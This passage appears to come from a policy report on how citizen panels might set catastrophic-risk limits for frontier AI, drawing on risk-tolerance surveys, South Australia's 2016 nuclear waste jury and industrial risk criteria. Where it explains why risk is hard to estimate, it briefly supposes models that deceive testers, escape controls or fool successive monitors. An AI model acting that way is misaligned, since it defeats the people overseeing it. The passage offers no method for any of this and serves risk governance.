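| Too uncertain to specify | 24% |

The remaining 15% presumably fell between 1% and 5%. People with similar careers therefore differed by a factor of at least 20, and a quarter of them would not name a figure. The answers are also imprecise, because "below 1%" covers both one in 200 and Compton's three in a million.

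The most widely reported finding was that 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at or above their own limit. This counts only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both, so their estimates might have been slightly below their limits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, all in the United States, and warn that people already interested in AI policy may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, supported the work. The survey is useful mainly because it asked the same people about both *p* and *p\**, so each person's estimate can be compared with their limit.

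### Whether discussion produces firmer answers

A panel would have days to consider such questions, which survey respondents answer in minutes. Deliberative polls question a random sample of people before and after they hear evidence, and two governments have used them to help settle disputes over nuclear power. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two half-built reactors. Support for finishing them rose from about 37% to nearly 60% in the final choice, when members had to pick a side. The undecided share had already fallen from 36% to 3%. In Japan, in the year after the Fukushima disaster, 285 people considered how much nuclear power the country should have by 2030. The share who wanted none rose from about 33% to 47%.

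The Korean panel moved towards nuclear power and the Japanese one away from it, so deliberation evidently helps people make up their minds rather than simply reassuring or frightening them. But both panels chose among policies, and neither had to say what probability of a meltdown it would accept.

Firm answers can still be inconsistent with one another. In a 2013 study of deliberative polls, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether participants came to see the options as lying along a single scale, with each person preferring options closer to their own favourite. If everyone does, the middle person's favourite beats every alternative in a straight vote, and majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Deliberation moved participants towards this pattern, especially those who learned the most. Deliberative polling should suit the choice of a risk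 limit well, since the options are numbers and already lie on a scale.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked about 200 people, working in small groups, to rank 22 dangers at an imaginary middle school, such as bus crashes and asbestos, based on written descriptions. Participants ranked the dangers overall and said how much weight they gave to features such as the number of deaths and how well science understood each danger. The two methods gave reasonably consistent rankings, and agreement increased after discussion. This is encouraging, but the participants were professionals on management courses, and none of the dangers could kill more people than there are in one school. The researchers also did not check whether participants would give the same ranking months later.

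Estimates of probability seem much less settled. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees were self-selected, and Soares was both a researcher on the study and a co-author of the book. The short arithmetic lesson tested by Coleman and colleagues had lowered estimates. An organiser who wanted a particular value of *p* from a panel could probably get it through the choice of programme.

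### A sequence of questions for a panel

The experiments suggest that organisers should begin with comparisons, give members a list of familiar risks ranked by size, and ask for a number only at the end. They should also ask about the same trade-off in several ways, because inconsistent answers show members where they need to think again. The table gives one possible sequence, with answers from an invented member.

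| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many times worse would it be for AI to kill everyone than to kill 10 million people? | 10,000 times |
| 2 | Would you rather face a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone, or a one-in-1,000 chance that it kills 10 million? | The chance of killing everyone |
| 3 | What is the longest you would wait for advanced AI, to cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 0.5%? | Ten years |
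| 4 | What extra chance of extinction would you accept to get advanced AI a year sooner? | 1% |
| 5 | What chance of extinction would you accept from one major release? | One in 10,000 |
| 6 | What chance would you accept from all releases over the next ten years? | One in 1,000 |
| 7 | What yearly limit should the law set? | One in 10,000 |

The member's two answers each sound reasonable, but they conflict if we multiply probability by harm. If extinction is 10,000 times worse than 10 million deaths, then a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is ten times worse than a one-in-1,000 chance of 10 million deaths, yet the member chose the extinction risk. Perhaps the member treated one in a million as zero. Someone who rejects this calculation could defend both answers, so the facilitator should ask for that defence instead of correcting the member.

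The answers about time also conflict. A member who would wait at most ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk treats each year of delay as equal to about 0.45 points, but then accepts a full point of risk to save one year. This comparison assumes that every year of delay is equally bad, which the member may deny.

The conflict between steps 5 and 6 is a matter of arithmetic. If the industry makes 20 major releases a year, there will be 200 in ten years, and at one in 10,000 each they carry a combined risk of about 2% (1 − 0.9999<sup>200</sup>). That is 20 times what the member would accept for the decade. To keep the decade's risk within one in 1,000, the member could accept a risk of only about one in 200,000 per release. The yearly limit in step 7 fits the limit for the decade, but before the vote the facilitator should restate it as 800,000 expected deaths a year and ask whether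 the member still accepts it.

Organisers could also check how much the method influenced the number members chose. Half the small groups might start at one in 100 and move down the ladder, while the others start at one in a billion and move up. If the groups that started at one in 100 end with a much higher limit than the others, the starting point largely determined the result and the panel is not ready to vote.

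The panel then has to combine its members' limits. The median is the natural choice, but it depends on how organisers count people who refuse to name a figure. Among the security specialists who named one, the median limit is between 1% and 5%. If the 24% who were too uncertain are counted as accepting no risk, the median falls below 1%. Organisers would have to distinguish members who can't decide from those who think no number could be acceptable, and decide how to count each group before anyone votes.

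None of these questions is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Panel members are the authority on what they value and can rank trade-offs, but they cannot supply that probability, because discussing it will not show them how a new model behaves.

A panel that tried to judge both how much risk is acceptable and how risky a model is could contradict itself even if every member was consistent. Suppose 33 of 99 members would tolerate a catastrophic risk of up to one in 10,000 and think a model's risk is one in a million, so they approve it. Another 33 would tolerate the same level but think the risk is one in 1,000, so they refuse. The last 33 would tolerate only one in a million and think the risk is one in 100,000, so they refuse too. Two-thirds of the panel then supports a limit of one in 10,000 and two-thirds thinks the model is below it, yet two-thirds wants to block the model.

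Leaving *p* to specialists avoids this, but specialists disagree far more than these 99 members do. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, which range from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to about 10–25% for the heads of leading AI companies. Some of the disagreement is about how governments will respond rather than about engineering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to prompt governments to act.

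The estimates are so far apart that a limit of 1% would permit development under LeCun's figure and forbid it under the companies' own. Somebody has to decide whether to act on the highest credible estimate, the middle one or the lowest. That choice depends partly on how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate the risk, so the panel could make it when setting the limit, preferably before anyone knows which model the rule would stop.

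## South Australia's 2016 citizens' jury on storing nuclear waste

In 2016 South Australia's government asked more than 300 citizens chosen by lot under what conditions, if any, the state should import other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds said it should not do so under any conditions. A panel on frontier AI would face a similar task, because the jurors had to weigh large promised financial gains against a small chance of serious harm, and much of their evidence came from an inquiry that had already recommended the project.

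### A plan to import spent fuel

South Australia already mines uranium, and in March 2015 its government set up a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, to consider whether the state should do more in the nuclear industry. Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former governor of the state, led the inquiry. In its final report, in May 2016, the commission found little commercial promise in most of the options but recommended pursuing a repository for foreign waste. Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* puts the amount at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, which is mostly spent reactor fuel, and 390,000 cubic metres of less radioactive material.

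The case for the repository was largely financial. According to Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump*, the Commission expected revenue of A$257 billion over 120 years against costs of about A$145 billion. It also said the project could succeed only with support from both main parties and broad public consent.

Jay Weatherill, the state's Labor premier, was enthusiastic about citizen panels and decided to seek that consent through two juries. The newDemocracy Foundation, a non-profit research group, designed them, and the company democracyCo ran the sessions. In Carson (2017), *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, the foundation's research director explains that juries were used because hardly anyone would read a Royal Commission report, which would leave public comment to interest groups that had already taken sides. The paper adds that citizens did not trust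 government agencies to report public feedback fairly.

The first jury, of 52 people, finished in July 2016. It had to read the Commission's report and identify what the whole state should discuss. It chose the waste repository as the most important subject and grouped the issues under safety, trust, community consent and economics. Carson found that both the jurors and the government were very satisfied with this stage, partly because nobody had to take a side.

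Officials then took those four themes around the state. They visited 120 places, including 31 Aboriginal communities, and more than 50,000 people took part, according to Weatherill's statement to parliament, printed in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016). In a separate survey of 4,000 residents, 43% favoured pursuing a repository and 37% opposed it.

### Six days in Adelaide

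Organisers recruited the second jury by lottery and matched it to the state's demographics, but not to its opinions on nuclear waste. They planned for about 350 people, the figure in most news reports, but Carson counts 328 who took part. About a fifth travelled from outside Adelaide. Some members of the first jury also sat on the second.

The jurors met on three weekends in October and November. They were asked, "Under what circumstances, if any, could South Australia pursue the opportunity to store and ..." The words "if any" meant that they could reject the idea outright.

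Speakers spent the first day explaining how the Royal Commission had worked, because activists had attacked its integrity. The speakers said too little about what the state would build, so jurors had to choose their questions and witnesses before they had a clear picture of the project.

The jurors chose most of the witnesses themselves. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who testified as an expert, describes the process in *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016). He had long supported citizen panels but also wanted the state to keep studying the repository. A reference group of 12 organisations selected 160 possible witnesses, and jurors took home a booklet of their short biographies. Manning counts five of the 12 organisations as opponents of the plan and only two as supporters. Late on the second day, organisers stuck 40 more names to a wall, without biographies,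 and gave each juror five stickers to vote with.

This system is easy to exploit. If all 328 jurors used all their stickers, a name would receive about eight on average, but ten jurors acting together could give one name 50. Manning heard that some jurors put all their stickers on one name. Since more than 100 witnesses spoke, a small group could probably get a favourite onto the list more easily than it could keep anyone off. Even so, the vote produced no economist who could explain the Commission's financial model.

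DemocracyCo tried to fix this by adding Tim Johnson, who had managed the modelling project for the consultancy Jacobs but was not an economist. It also arranged an extra session with Mike Young, the economist who had chaired the Commission's advisory committee on the modelling, and Richard Denniss, a leading critic. By Manning's count, Young had 12 minutes, while economists opposed to the plan had more than 100 over the day. Young told Manning that it was "the most biased process I have ever seen".

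The fourth day was the most productive. Jurors spent an hour in groups of seven telling each other what they had learned, then moved to new tables and did the same. Small groups wrote down the best arguments for and against the plan, sorted them into themes and drafted a page on each. Carson thinks the draft was good. But the fifth day ran late, leaving less time to revise it, and the finished report was rougher than organisers were used to.

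### Why two-thirds refused

The jury delivered its report to Weatherill on November 6. About 66% of jurors did not want the state to pursue the idea under any circumstances, and the report gave consent, economics, trust and safety as the reasons. A minority wrote its own report in favour of further investigation. According to LSJ's *Citizens assemblies reclaiming the normative power of law*, members of the majority heckled the minority as it presented its report.

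The jury objected that the economic forecast depended on unsubstantiated assumptions. For example, the Commission's consultants assumed that South Australia would win half the available market for foreign waste. A review quoted by the activist archive linksunten found "little support or justification" for this assumption. With a quarter of the market, revenue would fall below A$130 billion, and the project would lose money unless its costs fell too. The jury also noted that Johnson had confirmed the model included no costs for accidents.

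Some jurors doubted the economic study's authors as well as its numbers. The ABC journalist Stephen Long reported that the president and vice-president of a group promoting international waste facilities had co-written it. Linksunten adds that nobody peer-reviewed the study, but Manning says a panel of economics professors did. The Commission had appointed those professors, so their review might not have reassured a sceptical juror. Manning concedes that the Commission and Johnson both wanted further analysis to test the model, so the jurors were right to think it unfinished.

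The jurors were disputing the benefit, which the earlier discussion of frontier models called *B*. Under the rule *p\** = *B*/*H*, anyone who halves their estimate of the benefit should halve the risk they will accept. A panel asked to set *p\** for AI would depend in the same way on forecasts of cures and economic growth, and the companies that want to release the models make many of those forecasts.

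Aboriginal opposition strongly influenced the jury. Britain tested nuclear weapons at Maralinga and Emu Field, in the state's outback, in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of the land remains contaminated. The jury's report quoted Keith Peters, from the Aboriginal community of Yalata: "Any damage to the environment is damage to spirit and body". The jurors argued that Aboriginal elders had already refused and that the government should accept their answer. Manning objects that the jury heard only one Aboriginal viewpoint. Manning also reports being told that the juror who presented the minority report was Aboriginal.

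Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous. Aboriginal people make up about 2% of the state's population, so a proportional share would have been six or seven seats, still far too few to decide a vote. Weatherill thought one of the best results of the process was that the other jurors took Aboriginal people's views so seriously. This partly answers the worry that a representative panel will neglect a small group facing the greatest danger, because testimony can give the group more influence than its seats do, though that depends on who gets to testify.

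Emma Lawson and Emily Jenke, who then ran democracyCo, argued instead that evidence had largely calmed the jurors' fears about safety, and that general distrust of government had defeated the plan. Equality by Lot's *The solution to the ills of citizen juries is more citizen juries* (2016), a post on a blog that favours sortition, challenges this reading. In their report, the jurors called accidents inevitable and raised concerns about shipping and the security of the waste. They also wrote that *some* jurors were less concerned about safety, which implies that others were more concerned.

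Distrust of the operator is hard to separate from the risk itself. The chance of a leak depends on whether the government builds the repository properly, inspects what arrives and keeps paying for maintenance after the revenue stops, so anyone who doubts that it will has good reason to think a leak more likely. With AI, *p* depends partly on whether a developer would report an alarming test result or withdraw a profitable model. A panel could therefore reasonably refuse a model from a developer with a record of concealment and approve a similar one from another developer. A panel that distrusted the whole industry and refused every model, whatever the tests found, would be harder to defend.

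### What the government did with the answer

In July, Weatherill said, "Ultimately the decision will be made by the State Government" (InDaily, *Safe transport a key issue for nuclear dump*, 2016). That puts the jury at level 1 on the scale used by Ovadya and colleagues, where a panel only informs the decision.

On November 15, nine days after the verdict, Weatherill told parliament that the jury opposed the proposal "in its current form", although it had opposed the proposal in every form. He compared the jury's report with the survey, in which supporters outnumbered opponents, and concluded that only a referendum could show whether the public consented. If the public voted yes and the opposition Liberal Party restored the support it had withdrawn the week before, the local Aboriginal community would still have a veto over any facility on its land. For the time being, the government would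 not change its policy or the law, but it would "remain open" to the idea.

It was reasonable to argue for a referendum, because it would have let all the state's voters decide. Weatherill presented it as a reply to the jurors' distrust of politicians, but he had not told the jurors that a refusal would lead to another vote. The head of the organisation that designed the jury said the government had "stopped listening", according to linksunten's *Is South Australia’s nuclear dumping plan dead?*. Wendy Russell, an academic who studies deliberation, called the referendum a step backwards after such an investment in the jury.

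The referendum never took place. In June 2017 Weatherill said the plan was dead, and Labor lost office the following March. The jury probably contributed a good deal to the plan's failure, since the Liberals withdrew their support within days of its verdict and the Commission had said the project could not succeed without both parties. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) gives the jurors much of the credit. But their influence was political, and a government with a secure majority and a co-operative opposition could have carried on with the plan.

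A government that wanted a frontier model released could use the same methods if a panel refused. It could describe the refusal as a list of concerns about the current version, or cite a survey with a different result. A government that wanted to block a model the panel had approved could cite polls in which most Americans say AI is moving too fast. To prevent this, a law would have to state, before the panel met, what would follow from each possible answer and whether a later vote could override it.

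### Whether the process produced the verdict

Opponents of the repository took the result as proof of ordinary people's good sense. Green Left's *South Australian ‘citizens’ jury’ rejects nuclear dump* (2016) said the finding "made superb sense" as both science and public policy. Green, who campaigned against the plan for Friends of the Earth, saw the jury as the government's attempt to manufacture support, which would make the refusal more impressive. Carson has no such stake in the repository, but her foundation has a stake in the reputation of citizen juries. She thinks the jurors' report contained insights that neither the A$7.2 million Royal Commission nor a parliamentary inquiry had produced, and that it proved a jury need not be a rubber stamp.

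Manning suspects that recruitment largely settled the result, because people who hate nuclear power are more willing to give up three weekends to discuss it. Carson replies that about 5% of jurors held strong views, roughly the share expected in the general population. Chance cannot explain the gap between the survey and the verdict, because if 37% of residents were opposed, a simple random sample of 328 people would almost never contain 66% who were. Either the recruits differed from the public, or something changed their minds during the process. A secret ballot on the first day, like the opening poll of the South Korean panel on nuclear reactors, could have helped show which happened, but neither Carson nor Manning cites one.

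Pressure from other jurors is another possible cause. In the later stages, a group of opponents put red dots on their name badges to show they would vote no. Iain Walker, newDemocracy's executive director, says in the comments on Equality by Lot's 2018 post that 10 to 12 people were behind this, and cornered other jurors and insisted they wear dots too. He calls it bullying and admits the organisers were slow to notice. Carson recorded about 30 comments from jurors about intimidation.

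That is a serious failure, but it probably did not decide the vote. Two-thirds of the 328 jurors, nearly 220 people, voted no, so the faction would have had to turn more than 50 of them from yes to no to create the majority. The faction could have done more damage by discouraging supporters of the plan from arguing their case. One juror who favoured the plan told Manning she had considered withdrawing because of the stress.

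Some jurors made the opposite complaint, that the organisers wanted the jury to say yes. One, writing under a pseudonym, said the organisers "had one answer in mind" and that their pushing made the jury suspicious. Another described an attempt to control the choice of witnesses. Walker points out that the pseudonymous juror gave no examples, and that the reference group, which included conservationists and mining companies, never complained of bias. But Carson accepts that much of the government's publicity was one-sided. Jurors showed this publicity to the facilitators as evidence that the result was fixed.

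A false rumour also spread that newDemocracy's founder had energy investments that would profit if the jury said yes. His family's company had invested in solar power but sold that stake in 2014. The foundation did not correct the rumour because it feared seeming to interfere, and Carson remains unsure whether that was right. An organiser of a panel on AI would probably face similar suspicions, which would be more justified if an AI company had funded any of the organiser's work.

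Critics on both sides agree that the jury was rushed. The government allowed six months for the whole consultation, and Carson thinks a project of this size needed two years. The state was losing jobs, and politicians wanted a result they could show voters before the next election. Carson would also have divided the jurors into seven groups of 40 to 50, meeting separately for several days before coming together. Separate groups would have limited any one faction's influence. They would also have provided a check on the verdict, because if all seven had leaned towards no before they combined, nobody could have attributed the result to a few people with red dots.

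Russell puts more weight on the framing. The Royal Commission had already made a clear recommendation, and people expect a "jury" to return a verdict, so an open question about circumstances became a yes-or-no contest. She thinks a panel on such a divisive subject is more useful for exploring the conditions a government would have to meet. Emma Fletcher, a co-founder of democracyCo, now goes further, telling LSJ that the jury had "the wrong question" and should have considered the best economic future for the state.

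A broader question would have let jurors compare the repository with other ways of creating jobs, which seems an improvement, but it would also have made a clear refusal harder to express. Organisers who ask a panel which safeguards a frontier model needs before release assume that some set of safeguards would be enough. If they leave out the words "if any", members who disagree can only protest or leave.

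The South Australian jury's report would have been more informative if it had shown how many jurors held each reason for refusing. A juror who distrusted the forecast might have changed their mind after an independent study, while one who deferred to the Aboriginal elders would have needed the elders to agree first. Jurors who answered "under no circumstances" may still have been willing to tolerate some risk, since someone who doesn't believe in the promised benefits will refuse even a small risk. After a refusal, the organisers of an AI panel could hold a second secret ballot asking each member what would have to change for them to say yes, with "nothing" as one of the options.

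## Setting risk limits in advance or approving each model

South Australia's jurors judged one project. A panel on AI could likewise decide, one model at a time, whether the developer may release it (sign-off). Or it could write a risk criterion, a limit fixed before anyone knows which model it will stop, such as "no more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of killing everyone." Specialists would then estimate each model's risk and block any model over the limit.

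The main reason to set the limit first is that people argue differently once a model is finished. A company that has spent billions on training will want to find the risk acceptable, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends limits partly because they make such motivated reasoning harder. A panel could also become more willing to accept the risk after hearing from patients who hope the model will find a cure. But the paper also warns that a fixed limit gives the company a motive to produce a low risk estimate (*p*) instead of arguing for a higher limit (*p\**).

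### Limits in other industries

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and those in the bottom region are trivial. People may tolerate a risk in the middle region for its benefits, provided that the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator meets that test once any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. For a member of the public, the top region begins at a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year and the bottom region ends at one in a million.

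Those figures are limits on the risk to an individual. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year.

HSE based that general limit on a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where large industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable.

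Regulators often set limits of this kind using an FN-curve, which shows the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The limit is a line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach in its 1986 safety goals, which compare the risk from a reactor with the other risks people face. The first goal is that the chance of a reactor accident quickly killing an average person living within a mile should be at most 0.1% of that person's chance of dying in all other accidents. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal came to roughly one in two million a year. A second goal applied the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. The goals were not regulations, but they influenced later decisions about whether existing plants needed new safety measures.

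### Stretching a limit for chemical works to eight billion deaths

One way to extend the British limit to extinction is to assume that an accident ten times as deadly may happen only a tenth as often. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn advice for inspectors of hazardous sites, made this assumption. The number of deaths multiplied by the maximum yearly frequency then stays at 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or about one in 800 billion a year.

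The other rules produce very different results. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. A limit on individual risk can therefore serve directly as a limit on extinction risk.

| Existing rule | Yearly chance of extinction it would allow | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit on risk to a member of the public | One in 10,000 | 800,000 |
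| British boundary for trivial risks | One in a million | 8,000 |
| US nuclear goal for quick deaths | One in 2 million | 4,000 |
| British limit on accidents with many deaths, extended | One in 800 billion | 0.01 |

The limits in the first and last rows come from the same HSE document and differ by a factor of 80 million. They contradict each other when applied to extinction, although they complement each other at a chemical works, where one protects the nearest neighbours and the other protects the town.

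Extending HSE's accident limit this far goes beyond its intended use. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, which is already more often than the extended limit allows. That limit also depends heavily on the slope of the line. Dutch regulators have required an accident ten times as deadly to be 100 times rarer, and with that slope the extended British limit becomes about one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

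One argument for letting an AI company cause more expected deaths than a chemical company is that the chemical limit reflects the benefits of a single site. If frontier AI were worth a million times as much as a chemical works, the same ratio of deaths to benefits would allow a yearly risk of one in 800,000. This argument won't satisfy people who refuse to accept any risk of extinction in exchange for benefits. HSE gives them some support, since it believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

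Regulators also disagree about smaller disasters. For events that kill 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a British limit of one in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of one in a billion for fixed installations. A panel on AI could learn from other industries how to write a limit, but it would have to choose the number itself.

### From limits on risk to limits on ability

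At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. They could use either capability thresholds or limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published soon afterwards, proposed using both. A limit on risk is closer to what people care about, but testers can tell whether a model can help someone grow a virus far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a pandemic. The limit on risk should therefore come first and help to set the capability threshold.

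Suppose a panel lets a model add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack with mass casualties, and intelligence agencies believe that 100 groups would attempt one. The model stays within the limit if it raises each group's chance of success by no more than one in a million. Testers then look for the level of biological skill at which a model would give that much help, and that level becomes the threshold. If 1,000 groups would make the attempt, the limit for each group falls to one in 10 million. Neither the developer nor the government can do this calculation alone, because it requires the developer's knowledge of the model and the government's knowledge of the groups.

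Because risk estimates were so unreliable, the paper advised companies to consider them when making decisions but not to rely on them alone. It described regulators as the most legitimate choice for setting risk limits.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) finds that much of this work is still undone. Developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human experts, their own last model or a competitor's. If each developer compares its model with the latest one on the market, the total danger can grow while every model passes. Suppose the first model carries a risk of one in 10,000 and each new model is allowed to be 20% riskier than the last. After 35 more models, the risk could reach about 6%, because 1.2<sup>35</sup> is about 590.

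Adding up different kinds of risk is also an unsolved problem. A model could fall just within separate limits for weapons, hacking and loss of control and still be too dangerous overall. American regulators of rocket launches faced a simpler version of this problem. They originally limited the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. They could combine the limits because all three counted the same kind of harm. A panel on AI would have to decide how a loss of democratic rights compares with a number of deaths, or leave harms like the loss of rights out of the total.

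The wording of the companies' thresholds is also a problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with a biological weapon, are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7% on setting a risk tolerance because its framework implied a tolerance but did not state one.

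### Whether anyone can supply the probability

A limit on risk is little use unless somebody can estimate *p*, and the record of past releases helps very little with that. If a technology has been through *n* trials without a disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. After 100 major releases without a catastrophe, that bound would still be 3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million releases without a catastrophe.

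Aircraft engineers face a similar problem. The American limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. Engineers solve this by measuring how often each part fails and working out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model deceives its testers or escapes its controls. Two safeguards on a model may also fail for the same reason, since a model that can fool one monitor can perhaps fool another. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is.

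Another weakness of very small estimates is that the chance of a mistake in the analysis may be larger than the estimate itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2010 when discussing the safety of particle colliders. Suppose specialists put a model's risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the model and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times their estimate.

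Asking AI models does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of the true figure. Companies and evaluators mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. In July 2026, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, and METR tentatively agreed in its review, but nobody can compare "low" with a figure such as one in a million.

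In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) draw on research into rare and novel catastrophes. They expect estimates to give a very broad range instead of a clear line, and they recommend leaving a margin of safety.

Even under sign-off, a member who votes to release a model has judged, however roughly, that *p* is low enough. But members can also refuse for reasons that are hard to put in a formula, such as a developer's record of hiding bad test results. A criterion based only on the estimated probability would leave out such reasons unless the estimate already allowed for them.

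A panel could reduce its dependence on *p* by requiring developers to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when a risk is near the limit. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, worth about £13 billion, so a developer might have to pay up to £130 billion for that improvement. Specialists would still have to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk, but they could often show that one arrangement is safer than another without knowing how dangerous either is. The main question would usually be whether the developer had left out a safeguard that works.

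### Adding up the risk from many releases

Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2%, which he meant to cover AI development as a whole. If every release were allowed its own 2% risk, the risk would accumulate, as Häggström warns, and 35 releases at that limit would make extinction more likely than not.

The same arithmetic gives the allowance for each release. If *n* releases each carry an independent risk *r*, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 2% total over 35 releases limits *r* to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. At 20 major releases a year, the industry would reach that total in under two years. Spreading the 2% over 20 years, or 400 releases, would allow a risk of about one in 20,000 per release.

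The way risk adds up across models is probably the best argument for setting a limit in advance rather than approving each model. Thirty-five separate panels could each approve a 2% risk without any of them approving the combined risk. A panel that set a limit for the whole period would have to decide how much combined risk to accept, and a regulator could keep a running total.

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current safety methods have a hidden flaw that makes every advanced model turn against people. Then releasing 35 such models carries about the same 2% risk as releasing one, because they would all share the flaw if it exists. But if later models are more capable, each could be more dangerous than the first, and it would be wrong to give every release an equal share of the allowed risk. Specialists would have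 to say which risks the models have in common and which are new.

Counting releases also leaves out how long people use each model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how fast AI should advance, separates two dangers. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. A state hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe (1 − *e*<sup>−0.12</sup>). Sign-off happens once, but state hazard continues for as long as the model runs, and it may never end if the developer publishes the weights.

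A limit therefore needs a time period as well as a probability. A limit of 2% per decade resembles Aaronson's figure, but it would allow about an 18% chance of extinction over a century. A yearly limit of one in 10,000 would allow about 1% over the same century.

Somebody would also have to divide the allowance among developers. If it went to whoever applied first, developers would have a new reason to race. If each company got an equal share, a careful developer might have to stop while a careless one still had some of its share left. The government could auction shares, as it does with permits to pollute, though many people would object to selling permission to risk extinction. A panel could decide which of these methods is fair without knowing how models work.

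### How long a panel takes

Approval of each model also has to fit the companies' release schedules. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, o3 on April 16, GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. The gaps ranged from 29 to 113 days. Anthropic released four models between August 5 and November 24 that year, two of them 16 days apart.

Climate Assembly UK took ten months, including some delay from the pandemic, from sending its invitations in November 2019 to publishing its final report in September 2020. OpenAI released all five of those models in about the same amount of time. The Global Citizens' Assembly of 2026 took eight weeks to hold its 14 sessions, not counting the time organisers needed to recruit members. Because of delays like these, Landemore now wants to begin with an online consultation.

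Organisers could speed up sign-off by keeping a pool of citizens who had already learned the basics. For each model, they could draw 100 people and give them two weeks to decide. At 20 major releases a year, that would take 2,000 people, which any large country could manage. A delay of two weeks, or even two months, is short compared with the time regulators spend on a new medicine. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind a domestic rival because of the delay, although foreign developers might gain on them.

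Testing a model may take longer than the panel's deliberations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a developer finishes a model every two months and its testers need three months for each, it produces six models a year but only four sets of test results. The panel would then have to delay the other two models or vote on them without evidence. If laboratories published these times, a panel could set a rule in advance, for example that no developer may begin a larger model until testers have finished with the last one.

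Approving each model also requires a definition of what counts as a new one. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by only a month. A developer can also make an existing model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools or letting it work unsupervised for longer. Companies could release large changes as updates if only new names required approval, but the panel would spend most of its time on trivial changes if it had to approve every one.

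Setting a risk limit in advance avoids most of these problems, because one panel could spend ten months on it and leave regulators to apply it for several years. The limit also doesn't have to specify particular safeguards, so developers could adopt better ones without asking the panel again. But a limit can go out of date. A panel in 2024 would have had no experience of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. The law could make each limit expire after two years, or require the panel to reconvene if a model did something its members had never considered.

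### Models that stay inside the company

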